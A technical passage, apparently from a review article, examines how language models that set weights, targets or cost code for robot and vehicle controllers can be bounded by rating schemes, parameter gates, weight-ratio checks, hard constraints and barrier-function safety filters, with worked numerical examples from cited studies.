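Up to two rounds of feedback from failed simulations raised success from 65 to 90 per cent. *Language to Rewards*, running on the same new model, reached 27.5 per cent, but it has no automatic feedback, so the fairer comparison is with the 65 per cent. An adapted version of CoRAL, the free-form system, reached 77.5 per cent, but it consulted the model about once a second during execution.

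These results suggest that a template doesn't always reduce capability in exchange for safety. For a strong model on these tasks, the library more than doubled first-attempt success when there was no self-review, presumably because the model didn't have to invent terms for contact and grasping, which are hard to write. Lai and colleagues' result for strong models points the other way, though their programs weren't cost functions. Forty attempts per condition is also not many. But *Language to Rewards* did poorly with the same model, which suggests that the contents of the list matter a great deal, perhaps more than whether there is a list.

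Valid programs still failed. In one trial, the robot had to put an eraser on a box and let go, but the language model kept a term in the final stage that rewards holding the eraser, so the robot never released it. After a second failed run, the language model removed the term and added a stage for the eraser to settle. Programs that had succeeded in simulation succeeded in 32 of 40 trials on the real arm. Most of the failures were poor grasps, which the team attributes to wrong friction estimates in the prediction model, and a cost template can't correct those.

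### Ratings instead of weights

Language models are unreliable at choosing raw weights, which have no obvious physical meaning. That is why Martinez-Baselga and colleagues had the model in *Hey Robot!* give whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 instead. If the cost has $N$ terms and $z_i$ is the rating of term $i$, each weight is the rating divided by the mean rating:

$$w_i=\frac{z_i}{\bar z},\qquad \bar z=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j .$$

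Adding up the weights gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i=\frac{1}{\bar z}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i=\frac{N\bar z}{\bar z}=N .$$

The weights always sum to $N$, and none can be negative because no rating is negative, so no weight can exceed $N$. With five terms, a term gets a weight of 5 only if the model rates all the others zero. The model therefore can't outweigh a fixed penalty that engineers have placed elsewhere in the cost by giving a term a weight of a million.

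The division also makes every rating relative. Five ratings of 10 produce the same weights as five ratings of 1. If all five terms start at 5 and the model raises speed to 10, the mean becomes 6, the speed weight rises from 1 to 1.67, and the other four fall to 0.83. A request for more speed weakens every other term, including any for comfort or distance, although the model did not change those ratings.

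A rating of zero cancels a term, even one that the prompt in *Hey Robot!* makes compulsory. The term remains in the code, so a check that only looked for it would pass, but it has no effect on the solution. If the model rates every term zero, the formula divides zero by zero and the weights are undefined. Plain Python then stops with an error, but NumPy returns "not a number" with a warning and continues, so the software needs an explicit check.

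Ratings from 1 to 10 fix both problems. The smallest possible weight then belongs to a term rated 1 when all the others get 10, and the largest to a term rated 10 when all the others get 1:

$$\frac{N}{10N-9}\;\le\; w_i\;\le\;\frac{10N}{N+9}.$$

With six terms, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 4. The 2026 driving system by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues uses this scale and multiplies each weight by a constant that an expert chose for that term. The constant for predicted collision risk is 100, so if the software rejects ratings of zero, the final weight for that term can range from about 12 to 400 but can't reach zero. The prompt, as printed, still offers the model ratings from 0 to 10.

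Six ratings on a ten-point scale allow a million combinations, few enough for engineers to sample thoroughly in simulation. But in both systems the model also sets a target, the reference speed, directly as a number, which the division does not limit. When a simulated passenger said "We are very late, please be quick", the driving model set a reference speed of 20 m/s, twice the value it chose for calmer requests. Limiting that number requires a separate range check.

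Ratings that look ordinary can cause a crash, as one simulation showed. The car had to yield to another vehicle on a ramp and then merge. The researchers described to the model only the later part of the manoeuvre, when the car had already joined the lane and there was no immediate collision risk. The model rated speed 7, smooth acceleration 3 and everything else 5. When the researchers applied those ratings from the start of the manoeuvre, the car hit the other vehicle.

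Martinez-Baselga and colleagues explain that the cost did not prioritize collision risk because the description ruled it out. The mean rating was 5, so the collision weight was exactly the expert's normal value of 100, while the speed weight was 1.4 times its normal value and the acceleration weight 0.6 times. A very large penalty on risky plans also applied, and the model couldn't edit it. With a cautious description, the model produced a collision weight of 150 and little more than half the normal speed weight, and the car yielded safely. A rule that the collision weight must never fall below normal would have allowed the ratings that led to the crash.

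### Names and relations without numbers

Some designers go further and don't let the model choose any physical quantity. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, 2026) describes a simulated tabletop system in which a language model (GPT-5 mini) receives a summary of the scene and returns a few fields. The fields name the object to move, the place or object it should go to, the relation between them, a preferred direction of approach and any objects to avoid. Software rejects any answer that contains coordinates, joint angles, gripper widths, waypoints or a claim that the task succeeded.

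Ordinary code works out the geometry. If the model names a cup to avoid, the code gets the cup's outline from the depth camera, enlarges it by a margin that suits the gripper and the task, and registers the result as an obstacle. The model therefore can't make the margin too small. It can still name the wrong object to pick up, or omit the cup, which then gets no such margin.

The system completed 37 of 40 simulated trials, against 4 of 40 for a baseline that lacked only a second, local vision-language model, which helps to identify objects. Both systems separated language from geometry, so the difference in their results isn't evidence for that separation, although Tankersley and colleagues present it as support. The experiment shows that the second model was valuable and that a robot can do useful work under such a tight limit, but it can't show whether the limit prevented any accidents.

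In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the model choose a few numbers. The model (Claude Sonnet 4) controls a robot arm that pours liquids, beans and other materials. It does this through typed tool calls, which are structured requests that name a function and give its arguments. The pouring tool takes a container name, a tilt angle up to a fixed maximum and a duration. Software checks that the fields have the right types, the numbers are in range and the container is in the scene. It then fits the call into a prepared sequence of movements and tests the motion for collisions before the arm moves. If two cups match the request, the model may look again or ask the user, but it can't move the arm until the ambiguity is resolved.

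On the real arm, the system succeeded in 72.5 per cent of 40 pouring trials, compared with 50 per cent for a fixed script and 47.5 per cent for a version in which the model chose the order of the steps. That last version kept all the checks on tool calls, so the difference measures the value of a prepared sequence, not of typed calls. Automatic retries had a larger effect, since success fell to 25 per cent without them.

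In a separate test with fruit, the arm succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the system misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view, and the arm collided with something as it approached. The call was valid and the motion had passed the collision check, but the check used a slightly inaccurate model of the scene. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026), which applies typed calls to laboratory equipment, describes what such an interface provides as "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety".

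Both of these robot arms use motion planners, which search for a collision-free path to a given pose. The language model does not shape a cost function in either system, so the results apply to optimizing controllers only by analogy. For the delivery robot, an equivalent interface might accept a destination and either "routine" or "urgent", and the engineers' code would translate "urgent" into a target speed of 0.9 m/s. The model could then never request 2.0 m/s, but it also couldn't pass on a nurse's request to match the pace of a patient with a walking frame unless the engineers had included a word for it.

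## Limits on parameter values and on how fast they change

Engineers can also let the language model choose numbers, with a parameter gate to limit their effect. If a nurse asks the robot to match a slow walker's pace, the model can then propose a lower target speed without any special vocabulary for the request. Gan and colleagues describe such a gate for their tracked rescue robot in enough detail to check by hand.

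### The gate on a rescue robot

The robot crosses stairs and other obstacles on tracks, and supports itself with movable flippers at the front and rear. Its controller penalizes departures from a reference motion and from a set of precomputed commands. When an operator gives an instruction, the system sends it to a language model (Qwen-Plus) with the robot's recent motion, the current parameter values and a description of the optimization problem. The model replies with new values for parameters from a list of seventeen:

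| Group | Parameters | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking weights | Forward position, height, pitch, front flippers, rear flippers | 3, 0.5, 15, 5, 5 |
| Penalties on commands | Forward speed, front flipper rate, rear flipper rate | 0.001, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Flipper gains | Two for the front, two for the rear | 2.0 and 0.3 for each |
| Limits on change | Cap, blending factor | 0.18, 0.8 |
| Speed | Target, minimum, maximum | 0.30 m/s for the target |

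The gate then applies three steps to each number. If $\lambda$ is the current value and $\tilde\lambda$ is the proposed one, the steps are

$$\bar\lambda=\operatorname{clip}(\tilde\lambda,\;\lambda_{\min},\;\lambda_{\max}),$$

$$\hat\lambda=\operatorname{clip}(\bar\lambda,\;\lambda-\Delta,\;\lambda+\Delta),$$

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\lambda+\alpha\,\hat\lambda.$$

The first line moves an out-of-range proposal to the nearest end of the permitted range. The second caps the change at $\Delta$. The third blends the result with the old value, so with $\alpha=0.8$ the new setting is 80 per cent the capped proposal and 20 per cent the old value.

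Before blending, the software runs consistency checks. For example, the minimum speed must be below the maximum, and all weights must be positive. These two checks don't ensure that the robot can stop. A minimum of 0.1 m/s and a maximum of 0.3 m/s would pass, but the controller would then accept only plans that keep the robot moving.

Suppose the target speed is 0.30 m/s and the model proposes 1.50 m/s three times in a row. Gan and colleagues don't print their ranges, so assume a ceiling of 0.60 m/s:

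| Answer | After the range | After the cap | After blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.569 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.594 |

The cap and the blending slow the change, but only the range limits the final value. Without the range's upper limit, the target would rise by 0.144 m/s with each answer and pass 1.0 m/s on the fifth.

The gate limits how much the target speed can change per answer rather than per second, because it runs only when an operator gives a new instruction. One bad answer can therefore raise the target by at most 0.144 m/s, and the operator has a chance to notice before speaking again. The limit also delays corrections. If the target is 0.594 m/s and the operator wants 0.10 m/s, the first answer lowers it to 0.450 m/s, and it takes four answers to get below 0.15 m/s. A better gate might limit only increases in target speed and let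 decreases take effect at once. That wouldn't work for most weights, since neither raising nor lowering them is always safer.

### A cap that the model can edit

The model can edit the gate's own settings. Suppose it keeps proposing a very large cap and a blending factor of 1, and the gate applies the previous settings to each new answer. The cap then rises from 0.18 to 0.32, 0.63 and 1.26. After three answers, the gate allows changes seven times as large as it did at the start, unless the cap reaches the limit of its own range first.

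The model can also nearly lock the controller by proposing a cap of zero twice, which lowers the cap to 0.036 and then to 0.0072. Each later answer can raise the cap by at most 80 per cent, so the operator needs at least six more answers to get back to 0.18, and instructions have almost no effect in the meantime.

A harmless request could cause this, because Gan and colleagues use the same two numbers to smooth the robot's movement commands. If an operator asks for gentler motion, lowering the cap is a reasonable response, but it also makes the robot slower to stop. With a cap of 0.18 per control cycle, the speed command can drop from 0.30 m/s to zero in two cycles, or 0.2 seconds, before any blending. With a cap of 0.036, this takes nine cycles. Engineers could fix this by giving the gate its own constants and keeping them outside the editable set.

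The cap is also a single absolute number for parameters of very different sizes. With the default settings, one answer can change any parameter by up to 0.144. That is less than 1 per cent of the pitch weight of 15, so doubling the weight would take more than a hundred answers. But the same change can multiply the speed penalty of 0.001 by 145. The paper describes no normalization, but if the software first rescales each parameter to its range, a cap of 0.18 means 18 per cent of that range, which is far more sensible. For weights, engineers could instead limit the percentage change, for example to 20 per cent per answer.

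A fixed cap also ignores the robot's situation, so a step that is safe in an empty corridor may be too large in a crowded one. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes an alternative for targets. A reference governor is a component that decides how far to move a target towards the requested value:

$$\psi_{\text{new}}=\psi+\kappa\,(\psi_{\text{request}}-\psi),\qquad 0\le\kappa\le 1.$$

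It predicts how the system would respond if the target stayed at $\psi_{\text{new}}$, and chooses the largest $\kappa$ for which the predicted motion satisfies the constraints. The step is therefore larger when the constraints leave more room. The method depends on the prediction model, so if that model changes while the system runs, a target that was acceptable under the old model may not be acceptable under the new one.

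### Ratios between weights

Limiting each weight to a range gives less protection than it seems to. If every cost term has an adjustable weight and all constraints are hard, the weights affect which plan is best only through their ratios. Multiplying every weight by ten, for example, multiplies the cost of every plan by ten, so the best plan stays the same. Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, makes this point about a radio system in which a language model sets the priority of each channel.

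If weight $w_i$ can vary from $a_i$ to $b_i$, and $w_j$ from $a_j$ to $b_j$, with positive lower limits, then

$$\frac{a_i}{b_j}\;\le\;\frac{w_i}{w_j}\;\le\;\frac{b_i}{a_j}.$$

If the model can halve or double each of two weights, it can change their ratio by up to a factor of four in either direction. If the lower limit on the weight in the denominator is zero, the ratio has no upper limit.

For example, if the delivery robot has a distance target of 1.5 metres when it swerves around a person, it leaves a gap of $1.5\,w_d/(w_p+w_d)$ metres, where $w_d$ is the distance weight and $w_p$ is the path weight. If the model can halve or double each weight, the gap can range from 0.30 to 1.20 metres. If each weight can vary from 1 to 10, the gap can range from 0.14 to 1.36 metres. Engineers who want a gap of at least half a metre should check the ratio of the weights directly and reject any answer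 with $w_p>2w_d$.

Wadayama normalizes the weights before smoothing them. The software replaces negative values with zero, divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1, and averages the result with the previous weights. Each weight is then a share of the total, so the same blending factor works for all of them. But normalization doesn't limit the ratios between weights. If the model keeps giving a channel a weight of zero, the channel's share halves with each answer, and after twenty answers it is about a millionth of its original size.

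The overall scale of the adjustable weights matters if the cost function also contains a penalty that the model can't edit. This is a reason to keep the total of those weights fixed, as *Hey Robot!* does.

### Safe values in unsafe combinations

Checking each parameter alone can also miss combinations that make the controller unstable. In Lee's runaway system, with $a=1.2$, effort weight $r$ and terminal weight $s$, the controller multiplies the deviation at every step by

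$$\frac{1.2\,r}{r+s},$$

so the system is stable only if $s>0.2r$. The settings $r=1,\ s=0.5$ and $r=10,\ s=5$ both shrink the deviation by 20 per cent per step. An engineer who had tested both might reasonably allow $r$ from 1 to 10 and $s$ from 0.5 to 5. But with $r=10$ and $s=0.5$, both within range, the deviation grows by 14 per cent per step.

A cap on each parameter can lead the controller through such a combination on the way from one safe setting to another. Suppose the model asks to move from $r=10,\ s=5$ to $r=1,\ s=0.5$, and the gate lets each number change by at most 1 per answer, with no blending:

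| Answers so far | $r$ | $s$ | Factor applied to the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.09 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The smaller weight reaches its target value first, and the system is unstable from the fourth answer to the seventh. An immediate switch would have avoided this. On a robot that keeps its parameters until the next instruction, the unstable setting could last for minutes. The gate could instead scale down the whole change so that both weights move the same fraction of the way. In this system, every setting on the straight line between two stable settings is also stable. That isn't true of every controller, so the intermediate settings need checking too.

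Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, restricted a learned program to a catalogue of complete settings instead of giving each parameter its own range. They warn that unsuitable sets of weights can leave a controller with no feasible plan. For a simulated Volkswagen van on a racetrack, they searched for good combinations of five weights and two penalties on constraint violations, and discarded any that broke the controller's constraints or let the van stray too far from its path. This left 26 settings, and the program picked one of them every 1.6 seconds.

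Even before training, when its choices were essentially arbitrary, the program drove about as well as an expert-tuned controller. After training, it did better than any single setting in the catalogue. A language model could choose from a catalogue in the same way. But the catalogue is valid only for the vehicle the engineers tested, and Zarrouki and colleagues note that changing the prediction model requires new weights.

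The effect of a setting also depends on the situation. When Martinez-Baselga and colleagues simulated a merge into traffic, the car averaged 3.50 m/s with a target of 10 m/s and 3.52 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, because other cars held it back. On an empty road, the higher target would presumably have mattered far more. Similarly, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) found that weights that reproduce a strict order of priorities at one instant can fail to reproduce it at the next.

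### Results on the rescue robot

Gan and colleagues compared three controllers in simulation: their full system, the same controller with fixed parameters, and a policy that they trained by reinforcement learning. Each controller crossed a block, climbed stairs and descended stairs, three times each. The team scored peak tilt, peak rotation speed and peak acceleration on scales from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Averaging the three scores gives:

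| Terrain | Language model adjusts parameters | Fixed parameters | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single block | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Stairs, going up | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Stairs, going down | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| All three | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Overall, the language model's adjustments lowered the penalty by 42 per cent compared with fixed parameters. Nearly all of that gain came from the descent, where the fixed controller rotated and jolted much more. On the single block, the fixed controller's average penalty was about 18 per cent lower. On the way up the stairs, the adjustments reduced the tilt penalty but slightly increased the other two. With only three runs per terrain, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

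The team also drove a real robot over four indoor obstacles, but did not compare controllers there. None of these experiments tested the gate separately. The team did not run the system without the gate, count how often it changed an answer, or give it a deliberately bad answer to stop. The results suggest that adjusting the parameters can help on stairs, but they don't show that the gate prevented any harm.

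A gate's effect can be measured separately from the agent's. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes a language-model agent that supervises a simulated chemical process. The study ran the agent with and without its gate on the same scenarios and random seeds. It also recorded why the gate intervened, and in one set of tests 534 of 590 interventions involved a safety limit. That gate simulates each proposal, so the result doesn't apply to clipping and smoothing, but the same comparison would work for both.

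### Named parameters on a small race car

Baumann and colleagues use a simpler interface for their one-tenth-scale car. The prompt lists eleven parameters, each with a minimum, a maximum and a default, and tells the model to use these exact names and invent no others. The list includes:

| Parameter | Permitted range | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed error | 0 to 2 | 10 |
| Weight on distance from the racing line | 0 to 100 | 20 |
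| Weight on heading error | 0 to 100 | 7 |
| Minimum speed (m/s) | −2 to 5 | 1 |
| Maximum speed (m/s) | −1 to 10 | 5 |
| Maximum sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0 to 20 | 10 |
| Safety margin at the track edge (m) | 0 to 1.0 | 0.45 |

The software sends the new values to the controller through a standard tool for changing settings on a running robot. The paper doesn't describe any cap on the size of a change or any blending of new values with old ones, so a new speed limit can take effect immediately.

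These ranges leave the model a lot of freedom. It can set any of the weights to zero, so their ratios have no upper limit. It can also set the safety margin to zero or double the maximum speed to 10 m/s, and the controller will then enforce the looser constraints. A range protects a constraint only if the loosest value it permits is still safe.

The printed default for the speed weight lies outside the printed range. This may be a misprint, but if the software enforces that range, the model could lower the weight from 10 and then not be able to raise it back to 10.

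The relations between parameters are also advised rather than enforced. One written hint is to keep the maximum speed above the minimum, but the two were equal in the published answer to "Reverse the car!" and again, at 1.5 m/s, when the model helped the real car resume driving after a crash. With the second setting, every plan that meets the constraints moves the car forward at exactly 1.5 m/s, so the controller can't slow it down. The check on the rescue robot requires the minimum to be strictly below the maximum and would have rejected both answers. But the reversing answer was what the user wanted, so even a simple consistency check can block a valid request.

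To measure how well the interface works, Baumann and colleagues gave it four instructions in simulation: stay far from the walls, hold 1.25 m/s, reverse at 1 m/s, and drive smoothly. They compared the driving errors with those of the default controller:

| Model | Written hints | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 43.2% |
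| Qwen2.5-7B, with extra training | Yes | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with extra training and compression | Yes | 46.8% |

These figures measure how well the controller followed instructions, not how safe it was. The default controller was tuned to follow the racing line at normal speed, so it did badly when the instruction was to reverse. The team also cautions that the simulation results vary from run to run.

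Some individual results were worse than the default controller's. Without hints, a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, failed to complete the wall-distance test. When asked for smooth driving, it produced an acceleration error of 11.8 m/s², compared with 1.5 m/s² for the default controller. The ranges didn't stop a weak model from doing roughly the opposite of what the user asked. These models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the same loose limits would be the only check on their answers.

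### From bounded parameters to stable motion

The best theoretical argument for limiting parameters is the design template from Du and Chan, which treats the model's answer as an ideal setting $\theta^*$ plus an error $\delta$. If the controller's command $\kappa$ varies smoothly enough with its parameters, there is a constant $L$ such that

$$\|\kappa(x;\theta^*+\delta)-\kappa(x;\theta^*)\|\le L\,\|\delta\|.$$

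An error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the parameters then changes the command by at most $L\varepsilon$. The second condition is that the loop with ideal parameters must be input-to-state stable, which means that a bounded disturbance $d$ causes only a bounded deviation:

$$\|x(t)\|\le \beta(\|x(0)\|,t)+\gamma\big(\sup\|d\|\big).$$

The first term decays over time, and the second depends on the largest disturbance. If we treat the wrong command as a disturbance, the deviation is eventually at most $\gamma(L\varepsilon)$.

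Du and Chan allow the language model's error to exceed $\varepsilon$ with some small probability, but say that no one can generally supply such a bound, because the model can be confident and wrong. Restricting a parameter to a range does bound the error, provided the ideal value is also in that range. For example, if the target speed must be between 0.2 and 0.9 m/s, the model's answer can't be off by more than 0.7 m/s. There is no comparable bound when the model writes free-form cost code.

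The argument works well for many targets. If a controller corrects the robot's speed in proportion to its distance from the target, a target that is 0.2 m/s too high produces a constant extra push, and the speed settles 0.2 m/s too high.

It works less well for weights, because in the runaway system the error in the command grows with the deviation $x$. If the model outputs $r=10,\ s=0.5$ instead of the stable $r=10,\ s=5$, the command is wrong by about 0.34 when $x=1$ and by 3.4 when $x=10$, so no single $L$ covers every deviation. Engineers can calculate an $L$ for a limited region, but they then have to prove separately that the system stays in that region, which is much of what they wanted to show.

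Constraints can also make the command change abruptly. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) derives a command that varies smoothly with the parameters, but assumes that small parameter changes leave the same constraints active. Smoothness can fail when a person is standing in the middle of a corridor, because passing on the left or right may give almost the same objective value, and a tiny change in a weight can then switch the best plan from one side to the other. If the model lowers a hard speed limit below the robot's current speed, there may be no feasible plan.

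Repeated changes create another gap, because switching between two settings can be unstable even when each setting is stable on its own. Suppose a system has two deviations, $(x,y)$, which each step turns into $(2y,0)$ under setting A and $(0,2x)$ under setting B. Either setting alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. But if the controller alternates, starting with B from $(1,0)$, the deviations become $(0,2)$, then $(4,0)$, then $(0,8)$, and the nonzero deviation continues to double at each step.

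Keeping each setting for at least two steps would solve the problem here. *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (2026) gives a more general condition for a set of linear control laws:

$$\rho_m\,\lambda_m^{\tau_m}<1.$$

Roughly, $\rho_m$ is how much a switch to setting $m$ can amplify the deviation, $\lambda_m<1$ is how much of it remains after each step, and $\tau_m$ is the minimum number of steps before the next switch. If a switch can double the deviation and 90 per cent remains after each step, the controller must wait seven steps. At ten steps per second that is 0.7 seconds, and a language model is usually slower than that. If 99 per cent remains, the wait is 69 steps, or 6.9 seconds, and a fast model could easily switch too soon.

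A small cap on each parameter change helps, because smaller changes usually cause smaller jumps. A gate could also make the controller wait for some time, or until the system has settled enough, before accepting a new answer from the language model. In *Novel Multi-objective Switched Model Predictive Control with Feasibility and Stability Guarantees* (2025), a supervisor may switch objectives only when an additional stability condition holds.

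Both methods switch among controllers that engineers specified in advance, whereas a language model can choose almost any combination of parameter values within its ranges. Du and Chan say that stability under switches triggered by a language model remains largely unanalyzed. A catalogue like the one for the racetrack van would give engineers a finite list of settings, although 26 settings would mean checking 650 possible switches.

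## Constraints the model cannot edit

Ranges and caps limit the numbers a language model can send, but engineers still have to work out what each combination does. A hard constraint that the model cannot edit spares them most of that work because it holds for every combination and for generated code.

### Why the cost function doesn't matter

Let $\mathcal F(x)$ be the feasible set when the robot is in state $x$. The controller chooses

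$$z^\star\in\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal F(x)}J(z),$$

where $z$ is a plan and $J$ is the cost function. The controller searches only inside $\mathcal F(x)$, so the plan it returns satisfies every hard constraint, whatever $J$ is. The language model may have reversed a sign, forgotten a term or faithfully carried out a malicious request. The plan doesn't even have to be the best one, since any member of the set will do. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues rely on this in *Hey Robot!*, where the model rewrites the cost but not the collision constraints.

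The argument holds only if the model can change neither the limits nor anything else the constraint formulas depend on, and either condition can fail in practice. In the equations for *Hey Robot!*, the same set of parameters contains the target speed, which the model chooses, and the positions of people, which the collision constraint needs. The constraint is independent of the model only if the software lets the model write to the target speed but not to the positions.

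A feasible plan must also exist. If a cart is already too close to a person to stop in time, no cost function can make the controller find one.

The solver must find a feasible plan before its deadline. Many solvers try a series of plans that can violate the constraints until near the end, so a solver that runs out of time may return an unsafe one. A badly scaled or abruptly changing cost function can also slow the solver down. The software should therefore check each returned plan against the constraints and continue with the previous plan if the new one fails.

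Finally, the prediction model and the sensors must be accurate enough. Robust controllers, such as the one in *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026), allow for errors by calculating how far the real motion could stray from the plan. They then require every motion within that range, called a tube, to satisfy the limits. For example, if the delivery robot's speed can be off by 0.05 m/s, the controller plans for at most 0.95 m/s to stay within a 1 m/s limit. This margin protects the robot only if the engineers haven't underestimated the error.

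### Having a plan at the next step

Recursive feasibility means that if a feasible plan exists now, another will exist after the robot applies the first action. This keeps the robot out of positions where no permitted action remains.

The usual way to guarantee that the controller always has a plan within the robot's limits is to make every plan end in a terminal set, a group of states from which a simple backup action keeps the robot within those limits indefinitely. For a delivery robot, the backup could be to stand still, clear of obstacles. Suppose the current plan has 20 steps and ends with the robot stopped. After the first step, the controller can keep the other 19 and add one more in which the robot stays where it is. It can use this plan if it doesn't find a better one. The guarantee is harder to establish around people, because someone can walk up to a stopped robot.

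Dey and Bhasin write out the conditions for a linear system $x^+=Ax+Bu$. If $\mathbb X_T$ is the terminal set and $u=Kx$ is the backup action, they require

$$\mathbb X_T\subseteq\mathbb X,\qquad K\mathbb X_T\subseteq\mathbb U,\qquad (A+BK)\mathbb X_T\oplus\mathbb W\subseteq\mathbb X_T.$$

The terminal set must lie within the permitted states $\mathbb X$, and the backup action must stay within the permitted inputs $\mathbb U$. The backup action must also keep the state inside the terminal set after any disturbance in $\mathbb W$, where $\mathbb W$ also covers modelling errors. None of these conditions contains a cost weight.

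The stability proof does depend on the weights. It requires

$$P-(A+BK)^\top P(A+BK)-Q-K^\top RK\succeq 0,$$

where $Q$ and $R$ are the running weights on state and input, $P$ is the terminal weight, and $\succeq 0$ is the matrix version of "not negative". If the language model raises $Q$ and leaves $P$ alone, this inequality can fail while the terminal-set conditions still hold. Engineers often calculate $K$ from the weights, so the software must keep the old $K$ and terminal set after such an edit, or recalculate both and check them again.

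Lee's runaway system, $x^+=1.2x+u$, shows the difference. Suppose the controller looks one step ahead and a hard constraint keeps $x$ between −1 and 1. With an effort weight of 10 and a terminal weight of 0.5, the deviation grows by 14 per cent per step. Starting from 0.5, it goes to 0.57, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.97. The constraint then holds it at 1.0, so the system stays within its limit but never returns to zero. If a robot is held at the edge of its permitted range like this, even a small prediction error can cause a violation.

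A controller can fail if it has no terminal condition, meaning a condition on what happens after the horizon. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* includes simulations of a car on an icy curve with two comparison controllers that constrain the car's state only within the horizon. Both failed to keep the car in its lane with a 2-second horizon but succeeded with a 4-second one. A longer horizon can make up for a missing terminal condition, but it requires more computation.

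### Why soft constraints don't give the same protection

A soft constraint is part of the cost, so the argument about the feasible set doesn't cover it. Suppose the language model gives the delivery robot a target speed of 2 m/s, and the engineers have put the 1 m/s limit into the cost as a penalty of 100 for each m/s of excess. The controller minimizes

$$w(v-2)^2+100\max(0,\,v-1).$$

Above 1 m/s, the slope of this cost is $2w(v-2)+100$, which is zero at $v=2-50/w$. For $w\le 50$, that speed is no higher than 1 m/s, so the limit holds. For larger weights, the robot exceeds it:

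| Weight $w$ | Speed with the penalty (m/s) | Speed with a hard constraint (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Capping the weight at 50 isn't enough if the model can also change the target. With $w=50$ and a target of 4 m/s, the robot drives at 3 m/s. For a target $\psi$ above the limit, the penalty keeps the robot within the limit only if $2w(\psi-1)\le100$, so engineers would have to restrict the weight and target together. If the model writes free-form cost code, they can't rely on such a rule, because the model can add any term.

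A squared penalty is weaker near the limit. If the engineers use $100(v-1)^2$ instead, the robot drives at $1+w/(w+100)$ m/s, so even a weight of 1 puts it slightly over the limit.

Soft constraints are useful because the solver can always return a plan. With a hard clearance constraint, one noisy measurement that places a person a centimetre too close can leave the robot with no feasible plan. One solution is to optimize twice. The controller first finds the smallest possible violation, ignoring the language model's cost function, and then minimizes that function among plans whose violation is no larger. This prevents the function's weights from increasing the violation, but the controller has to solve two optimization problems in every cycle.

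### Controllers that have no hard limits to protect

Some controllers have no suitable hard constraints. CoRAL's planner caps commands, but it restricts where the arm may go only through the generated cost. In *Language to Rewards*, the robot's dynamics are the only constraint on the optimization.

A sampling-based controller such as CoRAL's could discard every sample that breaks a limit, but averaging the rest can bring the violation back. If half of the delivery robot's good samples pass a person one metre to the left and half pass one metre to the right, their average goes through the person. The controller could execute the best single safe sample instead of the average, but it would still need a backup in case all 256 samples break a limit. For these controllers, protection has to come from a separate component.

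### Safety filters

One common type of safety filter uses a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter lets $h$ decrease, but more slowly as the robot approaches the boundary:

$$\dot h(x)\ge-\alpha h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may approach.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards a wall at speed $v$. It can brake at 2 m/s², and $d$ is the distance left before it breaches the required clearance. Using $h=d$ would ignore the distance it needs to stop, so the engineers subtract that distance and use $h=d-v^2/4$. With $\alpha=1$, the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration $a$:

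$$a\le\frac{2(d-v^2/4)}{v}-2.$$

In each cycle, the filter measures $d$ and $v$, calculates this limit and compares it with the controller's command. It passes a permitted command unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest permitted one. At 1 m/s, the limit changes as follows:

| Distance $d$ (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −2 |

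If a harmful cost makes the controller command an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a distance of 0.75 metres, the filter brakes at 1 m/s² instead. In this example, the filter never requires more braking than the robot can produce, as long as the robot starts with $h\ge0$.

On a wet floor that halves the braking power, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 m/s, and the filter may leave it too little room. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot, the formula must include the person's speed. Conditions can also conflict. If a person ahead requires the robot to brake while a cart close behind requires it to keep moving, no command satisfies both.

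A poorly chosen formula can also cause failure. In the icy-road study, the lane formula was $1-(e/e_{\max})^2$, where $e$ is the car's distance from the centre of the lane and $e_{\max}$ is the limit. The researchers report that standard barrier constraints with this formula left no feasible command. This is probably because steering moves a car sideways only after a delay, so a constraint based on position alone takes effect too late.

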